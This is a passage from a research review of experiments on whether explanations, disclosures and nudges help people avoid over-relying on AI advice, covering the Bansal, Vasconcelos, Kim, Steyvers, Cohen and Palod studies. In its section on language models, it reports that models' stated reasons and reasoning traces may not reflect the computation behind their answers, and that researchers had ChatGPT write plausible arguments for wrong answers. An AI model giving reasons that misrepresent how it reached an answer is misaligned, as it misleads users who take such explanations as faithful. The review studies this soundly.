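| Structure of the choice | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Help with carrying out a decision | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| All nudges | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

For interventions that provided information, the full data were about 34 times as likely if the average effect was zero as if it was not. For interventions that changed the structure of the decision, the full data favoured neither conclusion, but the most precise results favoured a real effect by about three to one. Szaszi and colleagues are generally sceptical of nudges but also make an exception for defaults.

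This supports changing the structure of a choice, but not very firmly. The corrected estimates for structure have intervals that run from zero to more than 0.4. *Emotion Beyond Bias* describes a later synthesis of 14 meta-analyses. Structural nudges again had a larger average effect than information (0.40 against 0.23), but the difference was not statistically reliable. Correcting that synthesis for the tendency of small studies to report large effects reduced its overall average to almost zero.

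Some messages can still change behaviour even if the average effect of information is zero. Mertens and colleagues cite an experiment with more than 600,000 American households in which energy consumption fell by 2% because of regular letters comparing each household's use with its neighbours'. That is a small change for one household, but it is about the same reduction that a short-term price rise of 11 to 20% would achieve.

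### Disclosing a conflict of interest

The closest precedent for explaining an AI's answer is disclosure, which means telling people something about the source of advice so that they can judge the advice better. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested disclosure by having people estimate the value of coins in jars. The estimators saw each jar briefly from a distance and earned more for accurate guesses. Advisers could examine the jars closely and sent the estimators a suggested value.

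Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate. The others earned more when the estimator guessed high, which gave them a conflict of interest. Half of the estimators whose advisers had this conflict learned how their adviser was paid.

| Adviser's incentive | Average advice | Average estimate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate estimates | $16.48 | $14.21 | $2.27 |
| High estimates, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 | $3.35 |
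| High estimates, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 | $6.02 |

Estimators discounted the advice by an extra $2.67 when they knew about the conflict. But disclosure led advisers to raise their suggestions by $4.00, so the final estimates went up. Advisers therefore earned more, and estimators earned less.

Cain and colleagues give two reasons why the advice became more biased. Advisers who expect estimators to discount their advice have a reason to exaggerate in advance. They may also feel that exaggerating is fairer once the estimators have been warned. The estimators knew the direction of the bias but not its size, which is the situation Wilson and Brekke's correction model describes.

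Later experiments identified conditions in which disclosure does less harm or even helps. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people trusted an adviser less after hearing of a conflict of interest but felt more pressure to follow the advice, because refusing it would look like an accusation. The pressure eased when someone else made the disclosure, or when people could decide in private or change their minds later. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers avoid the conflict. Advisers who would have to disclose a conflict tended to turn it down, and their advice improved. Disclosure helped here by changing the advisers' behavior, so it didn't depend on listeners correcting for bias.

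An AI system does not feel licensed to exaggerate, so that part of the result does not directly apply. But users given a general warning about an AI's mistakes face the same difficulty as the estimators.

### Individuals and systems

Loewenstein later doubted much of the behavioural approach to policy he had helped develop. In *The i-frame and the s-frame*, Chater and Loewenstein (2023) distinguish policies that try to improve individual behaviour within existing rules (the i-frame) from those that change the rules and incentives (the s-frame). They argue that the first kind usually achieves little and draws attention away from the second. Companies have reason to encourage this focus on individuals. The oil company BP, for example, promoted the idea of a personal carbon footprint, which presents climate change as a matter of consumers' choices.

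By this reasoning, most nudges belong in the same category as training, because both leave the wider system unchanged. An interface that prompts a clerk to check an AI's answers could belong there too if the employer has left no time for checking.

According to *Scaling Nudges* (2025), Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, whose book *Nudge* made the approach popular, defend it in this dispute. Defenders of nudging reply that governments can both nudge people and change the rules, and that the line between the two is blurred. A law that enrols every worker in a pension nudges workers and changes the rules for employers. Defenders can also point out that small improvements are worth having when larger reforms have no chance of passing.

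Some experimental evidence supports the claim that small fixes crowd out larger ones. In *Nudging Out Support for a Carbon Tax* (2019), Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein found that people were less willing to back a carbon tax when they could also choose a default that enrolled households in green energy. The effect disappeared when the researchers told people how little the default would achieve and played down the economic cost of the tax. This suggests that people had been less willing to back the tax because they overestimated what the default would achieve.

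## Experiments that add explanations to the advice of prediction models

An explanation gives people information about the advice itself, whereas disclosure is about the adviser. The hope is that people will reject wrong advice when they see a bad reason for it. If a program recommends refusing a loan because of the applicant's postcode, a loan officer can judge the reason poor and overrule the recommendation. If the reason is good, the officer can accept the advice with more confidence. If this worked, people would follow more right advice and less wrong advice, which a general warning cannot achieve.

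Researchers first used prediction models to test whether explanations curb over-trust. These programs take the features of a case and return a label or a number, such as "high risk" or a price. The explanations usually showed which features had influenced the answer most.

### Early tests

The best-known experiments date from before chatbots were common. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted that earlier studies which seemed to favour explanations had used an AI much more accurate than the participants. Anything that made participants follow the AI therefore improved their results, but the AI would have done better still on its own.

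Bansal and colleagues chose cases on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 online workers, who judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. About 100 people completed each version of each task. Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation, which was either highlighting of influential words or phrases in the reviews or a short written argument for the logic questions.

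On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw the words its answer was based on were right 88% of the time. Explanations made no significant difference to accuracy on the other two tasks either.

For the beer reviews and logic questions, these averages combine two opposite effects. Explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, explanations helped even when the AI was wrong, possibly because most people could easily spot its mistakes. On the logic questions, people had little chance of spotting a bad argument by how it was written, because the researchers had used the same tone to argue for right and wrong options.

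Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, went further and showed some people the entire model. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a simple formula. Some saw only the formula's prediction. Others also saw how much it added for each feature, including $350,000 for every bathroom. Everyone within an experiment saw the same flats and predictions.

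The formula ignored the balance between bathrooms and bedrooms, so it overpriced flats with too many bathrooms. One invented flat had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the bathrooms alone added $1.05 million to its predicted price. People who were shown the formula could see this amount, yet they corrected the price *less* than people who saw only the prediction. People who saw a version with just two features were the best at guessing what it would predict but no better at deciding when to follow it, so the problem was not that the formula was too hard to understand.

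The later experiments suggest that people had overlooked the unusual flat rather than been convinced by the formula. When participants estimated every price before seeing the model, those with the visible formula became better at correcting the model's mistakes. When a note pointed out that a flat was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared. The extra numbers had probably distracted people from the flat.

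Experts should be better at recognising a bad reason. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested 457 American hospital clinicians on written cases of acute respiratory failure with chest X-rays. Some of the AI models advising them were deliberately biased; one, for example, tended to diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. The explanations highlighted parts of the X-ray, and the parts highlighted for the biased models were irrelevant to the diagnosis.

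Clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI. An ordinary model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with explanations. A biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 with explanations. Explanations thus recovered about 2.3 points of the accuracy lost to the biased model, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. They clearly did not protect clinicians fully, but the result is consistent with explanations preventing more than half of the harm or making it slightly worse.

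Other medical studies found similar results or couldn't detect over-trust. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans without AI, then with the AI's answer, then with an image explanation as well. Their accuracy went from 82.5% to 87.7% to 88.5%, and the gain from adding the explanation was not statistically significant. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit, but the researchers used only cases in which the advice was correct, so an explanation that made people accept all advice would also have raised accuracy.

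### What explanations add on average

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People working with an AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. This shortfall was 0.25 with explanations (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.43) and 0.21 without them (0.01 to 0.41).

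Explanations therefore made no detectable difference to joint performance, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers emphasize them less. But the experiments being compared also differ in many other ways. Opposite effects can also cancel out in joint performance, as they did in Bansal and colleagues' averages. The meta-analysis is good evidence against a large overall benefit, but it doesn't show that people ignore explanations.

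Who was better at the task mattered much more. Where people were better than the AI, the two together beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better, the two together fell short of the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues cite an experiment that used the same set-up for several tasks. In classifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. This is probably because people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. Someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one probably also can't judge whether a reason for calling it fake is a good one.

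*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a newer analysis, is a little more favourable to explanations. It used AI agents to collect 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. Experiments with explanations showed larger gains over people working alone than experiments without them (*p* = 0.002). The researchers treat this finding as exploratory because they tested many factors without correcting for the number of tests. We would also expect larger gains if explanations simply made people follow an AI that was better than they were. People and AI together still performed 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone.

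Another possibility is that people could learn to use explanations but rarely get the chance. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only 10 gave participants feedback on whether their answers were right. When people had both explanations and feedback, people and AI together outperformed the better of the two alone by 0.30 standard deviations, though the 95% credible interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. When people had explanations without feedback, the two together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better one alone.

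Feedback could plausibly make explanations more useful, because people who never find out which answers were wrong can't learn which reasons to distrust. But no study in the analysis randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, so something else about those experiments may explain the difference. Bansal and colleagues' participants received feedback after every answer. With explanations, they did better than both the AI and unaided people, but they did equally well when they saw only the AI's confidence.

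### Why reasons can persuade unread

People may respond to the presence of a reason without considering its content. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (1978), Langer, Blank and Chanowitz described an experiment in which someone asked to go ahead of people at a photocopier. The person sometimes gave a real reason, being in a rush, and sometimes an empty one, "because I have to make copies".

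| Share who agreed | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| Large favour | 24% | 24% | 42% |

The empty reason worked as well as a real one for a small favour but did not help with a large one. The exact percentages are unreliable because the six groups had only 120 people in total. Popular accounts often leave out the result for large favours, which suggests that people pay attention to the content of a reason once enough is at stake. Accepting one AI label among 50 reviews is more like a very small favour, so an empty explanation may still work there.

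*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband and colleagues, 2019) compared real and empty explanations from an AI program that recommended food. Users reported similar trust with either kind. The study had only 30 participants in three groups, so it could easily have missed a difference, and it measured trust, not whether anyone followed bad advice.

Even people who read an explanation may stop thinking about it too early because they believe they understand it. Rozenblit and Keil (2002) called a similar mistake the illusion of explanatory depth. People believed they understood how everyday devices such as zips work, but rated their understanding lower after trying to explain them step by step. Chromik and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, found that people without technical training likewise felt they understood a model from its explanations,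 and felt less sure after the researchers tested them. If people stop thinking once they feel they understand, a clear explanation could keep them from looking for mistakes.

An explanation may also help and harm the same person. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, had 200 people classify prices with AI advice and measured how often they gave up a correct answer for a wrong one. Greater transparency was directly associated with fewer such mistakes. But it was also associated with more trust in the AI's competence and a stronger sense that the AI was responsible for the decision, both of which were associated with more mistakes. These opposing associations could explain why so many experiments find no overall effect. However, the researchers randomly assigned only the explanations, so they can't be sure that trust or the sense that the AI was responsible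 caused the mistakes.

In *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) had 288 people judge eight loan applications with advice from an AI. They found no significant difference in accuracy between people who enjoy hard thinking more and people who enjoy it less, which suggests that laziness isn't the whole problem. Lists of influential features didn't improve accuracy, but counterfactual explanations, which state what would have changed the AI's answer, such as a higher income, did. People found counterfactuals harder to understand, which is another reason not to judge explanations by how clear they seem. But the benefit came particularly when the AI was right, because people then followed it more, so this is not good evidence that counterfactuals expose mistakes.

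### Choosing not to look

An explanation can't help people who choose not to see it. Alex Chan, an economist at Harvard Business School, had participants decide which of two unemployed borrowers should receive a real, interest-free loan of $10,000. An AI had labelled one borrower low risk and the other high risk. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, about 80% of participants chose to see this prediction, but only about 45% chose to see the explanation when they had the option.

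Some participants seem to have avoided the explanation deliberately. Those who earned more if the borrower repaid were more eager than others to see the prediction but more likely to skip the explanation, especially if they knew that it could involve race and gender. The difference in skipping was about 10 percentage points in one version of the experiment, and it almost vanished when Chan replaced the demographic information with arbitrary details. People who profit from a prediction may prefer not to find out that it depends on a borrower's race.

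A second experiment removed the conflict between profit and fairness. Participants considered a loan that the AI had labelled high risk, perhaps because the applicant had not worked for two years, and said how much they would pay to learn whether that was the reason. They then learned that the applicant had studied full time for a professional certificate during those two years. This should have made the explanation more valuable, because participants now knew that the label was probably wrong if it was based on the employment gap.

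Instead, they offered 25.6% less. Their offers rose, by 23.7%, only when Chan guided them through the logic. These people had useful knowledge that the AI lacked, but they didn't realize they needed the AI's reason to use that knowledge.

### When checking is worth the effort

The main alternative to these psychological accounts is that over-reliance is a choice. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they would gain by it, which is the reasoning behind resource-rational analysis. If checking the explanation takes as much work as doing the task, people have no more reason to check than they would have without it.

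Suppose that a correct answer earns 10 cents, that accepting the AI's answer unread is right 80% of the time, and that checking raises this to 95%. Checking is then worth 0.15 × 10 = 1.5 cents. It pays if the effort feels like a cost of 1 cent, but not if it feels like 3. In general, with a reward *R* and an effort cost *c*, checking pays when

*R* × (accuracy with checking − accuracy without) > *c*.

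| Reward for a correct answer | Value of checking | Worth an effort of 1 cent? | Worth an effort of 3 cents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cent | 0.15 cents | No | No |
| 10 cents | 1.5 cents | Yes | No |
| 50 cents | 7.5 cents | Yes | Yes |

An explanation that cuts the effort of checking from 3 cents to 1 would change what a person does for a 10-cent reward, but not for the other two rewards. Checking is less worthwhile when the AI is better. If the AI were right 94% of the time and checking still raised accuracy to 95%, a check would be worth only a tenth of a cent for the 10-cent reward. Skipping a check can be sensible for the person deciding but bad for others, since a loan officer who skips one doesn't bear the applicant's loss.

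Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 people. Participants chose which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Some also saw an explanation, usually the AI's path drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it carefully could see the mistake.

In the first study, the drawn path made no difference to over-reliance on small mazes, which people could easily solve themselves. The researchers had predicted that it would reduce over-reliance on both medium and large mazes, but it did so only on the largest, a grid of 50 by 50 squares. They suggest that the medium mazes were not hard enough. This is plausible, but a theory is difficult to refute if researchers can decide what counts as hard after seeing the results.

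The second study replaced the drawn path with written directions such as "left, up, right", which take much more effort to check. People who received these directions accepted more wrong answers than people who saw the drawn path, and about as many as people who received no explanation. This counts against the idea that any explanation makes people more trusting, at least in mazes.

The third study made mistakes more obvious. When the path changed colour after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer. But only 15 people saw this version, and each saw only a few wrong answers, so the true rate of accepting them may not be zero.

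In the fourth study, 114 people earned either 1 cent or 50 cents for each large maze they got right. They accepted fewer wrong answers when the reward was larger. This is some of the best evidence for the account, because the size of the reward did not change the maze, the advice or the explanation.

The fifth study tried to measure, in money, how much people value saving effort. Participants repeatedly chose between a maze with only the AI's answer, for a fixed payment, and a maze that also came with an explanation, for a lower payment. On medium mazes, they were willing to give up about 1.9 cents more for the drawn path than for the written directions, which supports the claim that people care about effort. But on mazes of that size, the drawn path had not significantly reduced over-reliance compared with no explanation. People may pay for an explanation because it makes the work easier,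 without using it to catch the AI's mistakes.

The mazes also suited explanations unusually well. The AI's errors were always visible in its path, people needed no special knowledge to recognise a wall, and every maze had one correct exit. Few real explanations have these advantages. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), Vasconcelos said that developers have few kinds of explanation that take much less work to check than doing the task itself, and added, "Maybe we need to build some."

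### Explanations that make an answer easy to verify

In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) argue more generally that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let a person verify the model's answer. They argue that it matters much less whether an explanation faithfully describes how the model reached that answer.

They compare two explanations that look alike because both highlight a piece of text. If someone asks where Albert Einstein was born and the AI answers "Ulm", a highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia is enough to confirm the answer. If the AI calls a film review positive and highlights praise for the special effects, the reader still has to check the rest of the review, because it may end by calling the film terrible. This is true even if the highlighted words are what influenced the model.

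An AI can give a convincing reason for a wrong answer, which Fok and Weld call a plausible but wrong explanation. It can also give a bad reason for a right answer. A person who judges the answer by its explanation will then reject good advice. A person who avoids this mistake still has to solve the problem from scratch, so the explanation saves no time.

Even a poor AI can be useful if people can check its answers. For example, a person might classify 80% of images correctly, while an AI gets only 10% right but lets the person see at a glance whether each answer is correct. The person could accept the AI's correct answers and classify the other images alone, for an accuracy of 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 82%. If the person couldn't check the answers, they would do best to ignore the AI.

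Small changes to a task can remove this benefit. A drawn path shows that an exit can be reached, but it doesn't show which of three exits is nearest. For that, people would need to see the shortest path to each. And nobody can verify in advance whether a defendant will commit another crime, because that depends partly on events that haven't happened yet. Many of the early experiments on explanations used prediction tasks like this, so their failures may be due more to the fact that predictions can't be checked in advance than to the explanations themselves.

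To support the claim, Fok and Weld list 29 tasks from earlier studies. In the five where they judged that explanations allowed verification, people and AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, they did not. In the remaining three they did, but they did equally well without explanations. Fok and Weld made these judgments themselves after the results were published, so knowing the results could have influenced them. A fairer test would have independent judges rate how easy each explanation makes verification before anyone runs the experiment.

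How easily someone can verify an explanation also depends on what they know. A radiologist may see at once that a highlighted area lies outside the lung, which a patient couldn't tell. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study presumably knew enough to reject irrelevant highlights, but few seem to have used that knowledge, so being able to verify an answer is evidently not enough if people don't try.

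### Can people help it?

If people accept wrong advice because they can't help it, paying them more should make little difference. Wilson and colleagues found roughly this for anchoring, which a prize for accuracy did not reduce. In the mazes, however, a larger reward did reduce over-reliance. At least some over-reliance therefore differs from a bias like anchoring, and a theory of why warnings about anchors fail may not explain it. The comparison is loose because the anchoring experiment was small and the gap between the maze rewards, 1 cent and 50 cents, was very large.

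However, the effort of checking does not easily explain all the results. Bansal and colleagues paid people 5 cents for each review they judged correctly, with a bonus for getting more than 90% right. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that explanations failed in that study because the reviews were easy to judge without help and the arguments for the logic questions were hard to follow. That could explain why explanations did no good, but not why they made people *less* accurate when the AI was wrong. To explain that, we would also have to assume that explanations made the AI seem more reliable, so that checking seemed less worthwhile. People would then be choosing sensibly, but based on a belief that the explanations had distorted.

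Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that a note about unusual flats improved people's corrections without any change in the reward. This suggests a different problem, because people can't weigh the effort of a check that hasn't occurred to them. Similarly, Chan's participants didn't see the value of an explanation until he stated it explicitly.

A better experiment would vary the reward and the effort of checking independently, and record whether each person checked. If over-reliance is a choice, people should check more when the reward is high or the effort is low, and those who check should reject wrong answers. If explanations persuade people against their will, those who check should still accept more wrong answers than people who saw no explanation. The researchers would need to measure each person's dislike of effort beforehand. Otherwise, they could explain any result by assuming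 that checking was more or less tiresome than it looked.

Researchers would also have to distinguish people who check an explanation from those who only look at it. A click, as in Chan's experiment, shows only that someone opened the explanation. Asking people to mark the step they think is wrong would show whether they had found the flaw, but it would also prompt them to look for one. Some participants should therefore do the task without that request, so that the researchers can see how much it changes what people do.

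## Experiments with explanations written by language models

Prediction models are usually explained with feature lists or highlighted images. A language model's explanation is fluent prose, and it accompanies almost every answer, whether or not the user wants reasons. The same model can also write fluent reasons for opposite answers. For an experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) produced plausible explanations of wrong answers by asking ChatGPT why each one was correct. These explanations resembled ChatGPT's ordinary replies.

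The reasons a language model states may not match the computation that produced its answer, even when nobody has asked it to defend a particular answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites work by Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Chen and colleagues (2025) as evidence of this. The mismatch can occur even in a reasoning trace, which the model writes before the answer. Companies often show users only a summary of the trace, which is one step further from the computation.

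Many readers assume that a language model's explanation reflects how it reached its answer. In a preliminary study by Kim and colleagues, 9 of 16 people treated ChatGPT's replies as at least a somewhat faithful account of how it had reached its answers. Three others, who all knew a lot about language models, firmly rejected the idea. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, people rated real reasoning traces as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer in 56.5% of cases. They said the same in 83% of cases about explanations by a second model, which had played no part in producing the answer.

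How much an explanation's faithfulness matters depends on what the reader wants to know. Someone can check a proof without knowing where it came from, which is why Fok and Weld think faithfulness matters less than verifiability. But someone refused a loan wants to know what caused the refusal, and a well-written explanation may not show this. The experiments with language models have mostly tested whether people can tell if an answer is right.

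### Explanations, sources and contradictions

In their main experiment, Kim and colleagues gave 308 Americans difficult factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. For each question, people saw one reply from a fictitious assistant called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Some replies contained only an answer, while others added an explanation, links to sources or both.

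| What the reply contained | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

People who saw only the answer agreed more often with wrong answers than with right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Adding an explanation raised agreement with right answers by 11.0 percentage points and with wrong answers by 4.6. Explanations therefore increased over-reliance but still made people slightly more accurate. If the same rates held for other assistants, an explanation would improve accuracy whenever the assistant was right more than about 30% of the time.

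Sources without an explanation made participants agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones, as designers hope explanations will. Yet 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened one were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't, but the people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with. The links were all real and mostly accurate, which is not always true of the sources a language model gives. Some participants wrote that the presence of links made a reply more credible, so bad links might do harm even if nobody opened them.

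Adding an explanation to the sources raised agreement with right answers by 6.5 points and with wrong answers by 8.7. On these figures, people are more accurate with sources alone if the assistant is right less than about 57% of the time. Above that, adding the explanation improves accuracy, even though people accept more mistakes.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta answered "yes" to the question about Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which put Brazil's share at roughly half. People agreed with wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself (69.7%) than when it was consistent (83.3%), but they still accepted most of them. The contradictions were not planted, and those three questions may have differed from the rest in other ways. However, Kim and colleagues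 cite a smaller fact-checking study by Si and colleagues that also found less over-reliance when explanations were inconsistent.

### Length and persuasive wording

Readers also respond to features of an explanation that are unrelated to whether the answer is right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the probability that a model's answer was correct. They compared these estimates with the probability the model had assigned to the answer, which users don't normally see.

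To measure discrimination, the researchers calculated how often a randomly chosen right answer got a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 50%. The models' internal probabilities scored between 75% and 78%, but people who read the models' usual explanations scored only about 59% or 60%. The internal probabilities therefore contained information about likely mistakes that the explanations did not convey to readers.

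In a second experiment, the length of the explanations varied. The median length of long explanations was 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and that of short ones was 24 to 34. A third kind gave no reasons, only a statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with the bare statement.

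Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, so that "I am not sure" came with answers the model had given a low probability. People's estimates were better in these cases, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no better. Most participants didn't know enough to correct an answer they doubted. When they overruled the AI, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right on 39% of the same questions. Accurate expressions of doubt would be more useful to someone who could look the answer up or pass the question to an expert.

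If long explanations win people over, explanations written to persuade might do more damage. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested this with 320 people, who predicted either whether a student would pass a course or whether someone's income was above a threshold. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, and three quarters also saw an explanation, which was neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive.

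The researchers predicted that more persuasive explanations would make people follow the AI more and judge less accurately. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (*p* = 0.44). People followed the AI more with a neutral explanation than with none, but explanations written to be extremely persuasive did not increase this further. These contained exaggerated and manipulative language, which may have put readers off.

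In an exploratory analysis, much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. Participants learned after every decision whether they had been right, so feedback was evidently not enough to teach them which explanations to distrust. There may have been little to learn, because no argument about a student's study time and absences can establish whether that student passed.

### Visual puzzles and law-school questions

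Explanations seem to help more when the reader can compare them with the problem. In *The Persuasion Paradox*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments in which they paid science and engineering students for each correct answer. The first two used visual puzzles with one panel missing from a three-by-three grid of shapes, and the third used logic questions from the American law school admission test.

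In the first experiment, 27 students answered each puzzle alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation. They could change their answer each time.

| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Seeing the AI's answer made students more accurate but no more confident, and the explanation raised only their confidence. However, the figures combine explanations written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet with heatmaps showing which parts of the puzzle had influenced a different model.

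The explanations also did not lead students to accept more wrong answers. When the AI was wrong, students' accuracy was 33.7% both before and after the explanation. When the AI was right, their accuracy fell from 64.8% to 62.0%. Students had already decided whether to follow the AI before they saw the explanation, so it had less opportunity to change their answers. The published percentages imply that the AI was right in 108 of the 206 trials in this analysis, or 52%, although the researchers had told students to expect about 76%. That expectation may have made students more inclined to follow the AI from the start.

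The second and third experiments divided 180 students into groups of 20, and each group saw a different kind of help. Everyone answered ten questions, and the AI was right on six. Instead of an explanation, some groups saw the probability the model assigned to each option.

| Task and help given | Followed right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, AI's written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
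| Puzzles, probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Law questions, AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Law questions, AI's written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Law questions, experts' written explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Law questions, probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

On the puzzles, students who saw only the AI's answer were right 53.5% of the time, so a written explanation added little. Students with written explanations corrected 13 of the AI's 80 mistakes, compared with 30 of 80 for students who saw probabilities. The abstract of *The Persuasion Paradox* describes this as substantially suppressing people's ability to recover from errors. In a revised version, Cohen and colleagues chose a more cautious title and reported that the difference in recovery was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.055). The groups were too small for this result to establish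 that written explanations impair recovery, or to give much reason to dismiss the possibility.

On the law questions, the AI's explanations helped students follow more of its right answers and correct more of its wrong ones. Their accuracy was 72.5%, compared with the AI's own 60%, but they still left more than half of its mistakes uncorrected. The experiment had no group working without the AI, so it is unclear how well these students would have done alone. The paper also reports the same test statistic for recovery and accuracy, which is unlikely for two different measures and may be a misprint.

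Bansal and colleagues found no such benefit on questions from the same test, perhaps because the good and bad arguments in their study sounded alike. In this experiment, a language model chose the wrong answers and then defended them, and its arguments may have contained more visible gaps. Explanations by experts helped less than the model's, which is harder to explain, but with 20 people in each group the difference could be due to chance.

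Cohen and colleagues suggest that the form of the task matters, because a reader can compare a verbal argument with a written question line by line but has to translate a description of shapes back into a picture. They acknowledge that the two tasks also differed in the models used and the quality of the explanations, so their experiments can't show which difference was responsible.

They also conclude that trust and perceived clarity are poor guides to performance. The first experiment supports this, since confidence rose but accuracy did not. The ratings in the other two experiments do not support it, because students were most accurate with the format they rated highest for trust and clarity. That format was the probabilities on the puzzles and the AI's written explanations on the law questions.

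### False trust and arguments on both sides

If an explanation persuades because it argues for only one side, adding the case against might help. Palod and colleagues tested this with mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. They recruited people who had finished high school, assuming they could follow an explanation but not solve most of the problems. Each person judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four of which were wrong, and earned 25 cents for each answer they correctly identified as right or wrong.

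There were five groups of 25 people. One saw only the answer. The others also saw the full reasoning trace, a summary of it, an argument for the answer, or arguments both for and against it. The main measure was what the researchers call false trust:

false trust = wrong answers judged correct ÷ all answers judged correct.

False trust is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. It equals *F*(1 − *p*) ÷ [*Hp* + *F*(1 − *p*)], where *H* is the rate of accepting right answers, *F* is the rate of accepting wrong ones and *p* is the share of all answers that are right. A lower figure means that the person is better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Despite its name, false trust is not quite a measure of gullibility. When half the answers are wrong, someone who accepts every answer has a false trust of 50%, and so on average does someone who accepts answers by tossing a coin.

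False trust also depends heavily on how accurate the AI is. The group that saw reasoning traces accepted 75.0% of right answers and 54.0% of wrong ones, which gives a false trust rate of 42% when half the answers are right. If the AI were right 90% of the time and the group still accepted answers at these rates, false trust would be 7%. It therefore makes sense to compare false trust between studies only if their AIs were about equally accurate.

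| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | Accuracy | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.8% | 0.16 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.4% | 0.57 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 56.2% | 0.39 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.3% | 0.44 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% | 0.54 |

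The last column is the measure of discrimination from signal detection theory, calculated here from the acceptance rates.

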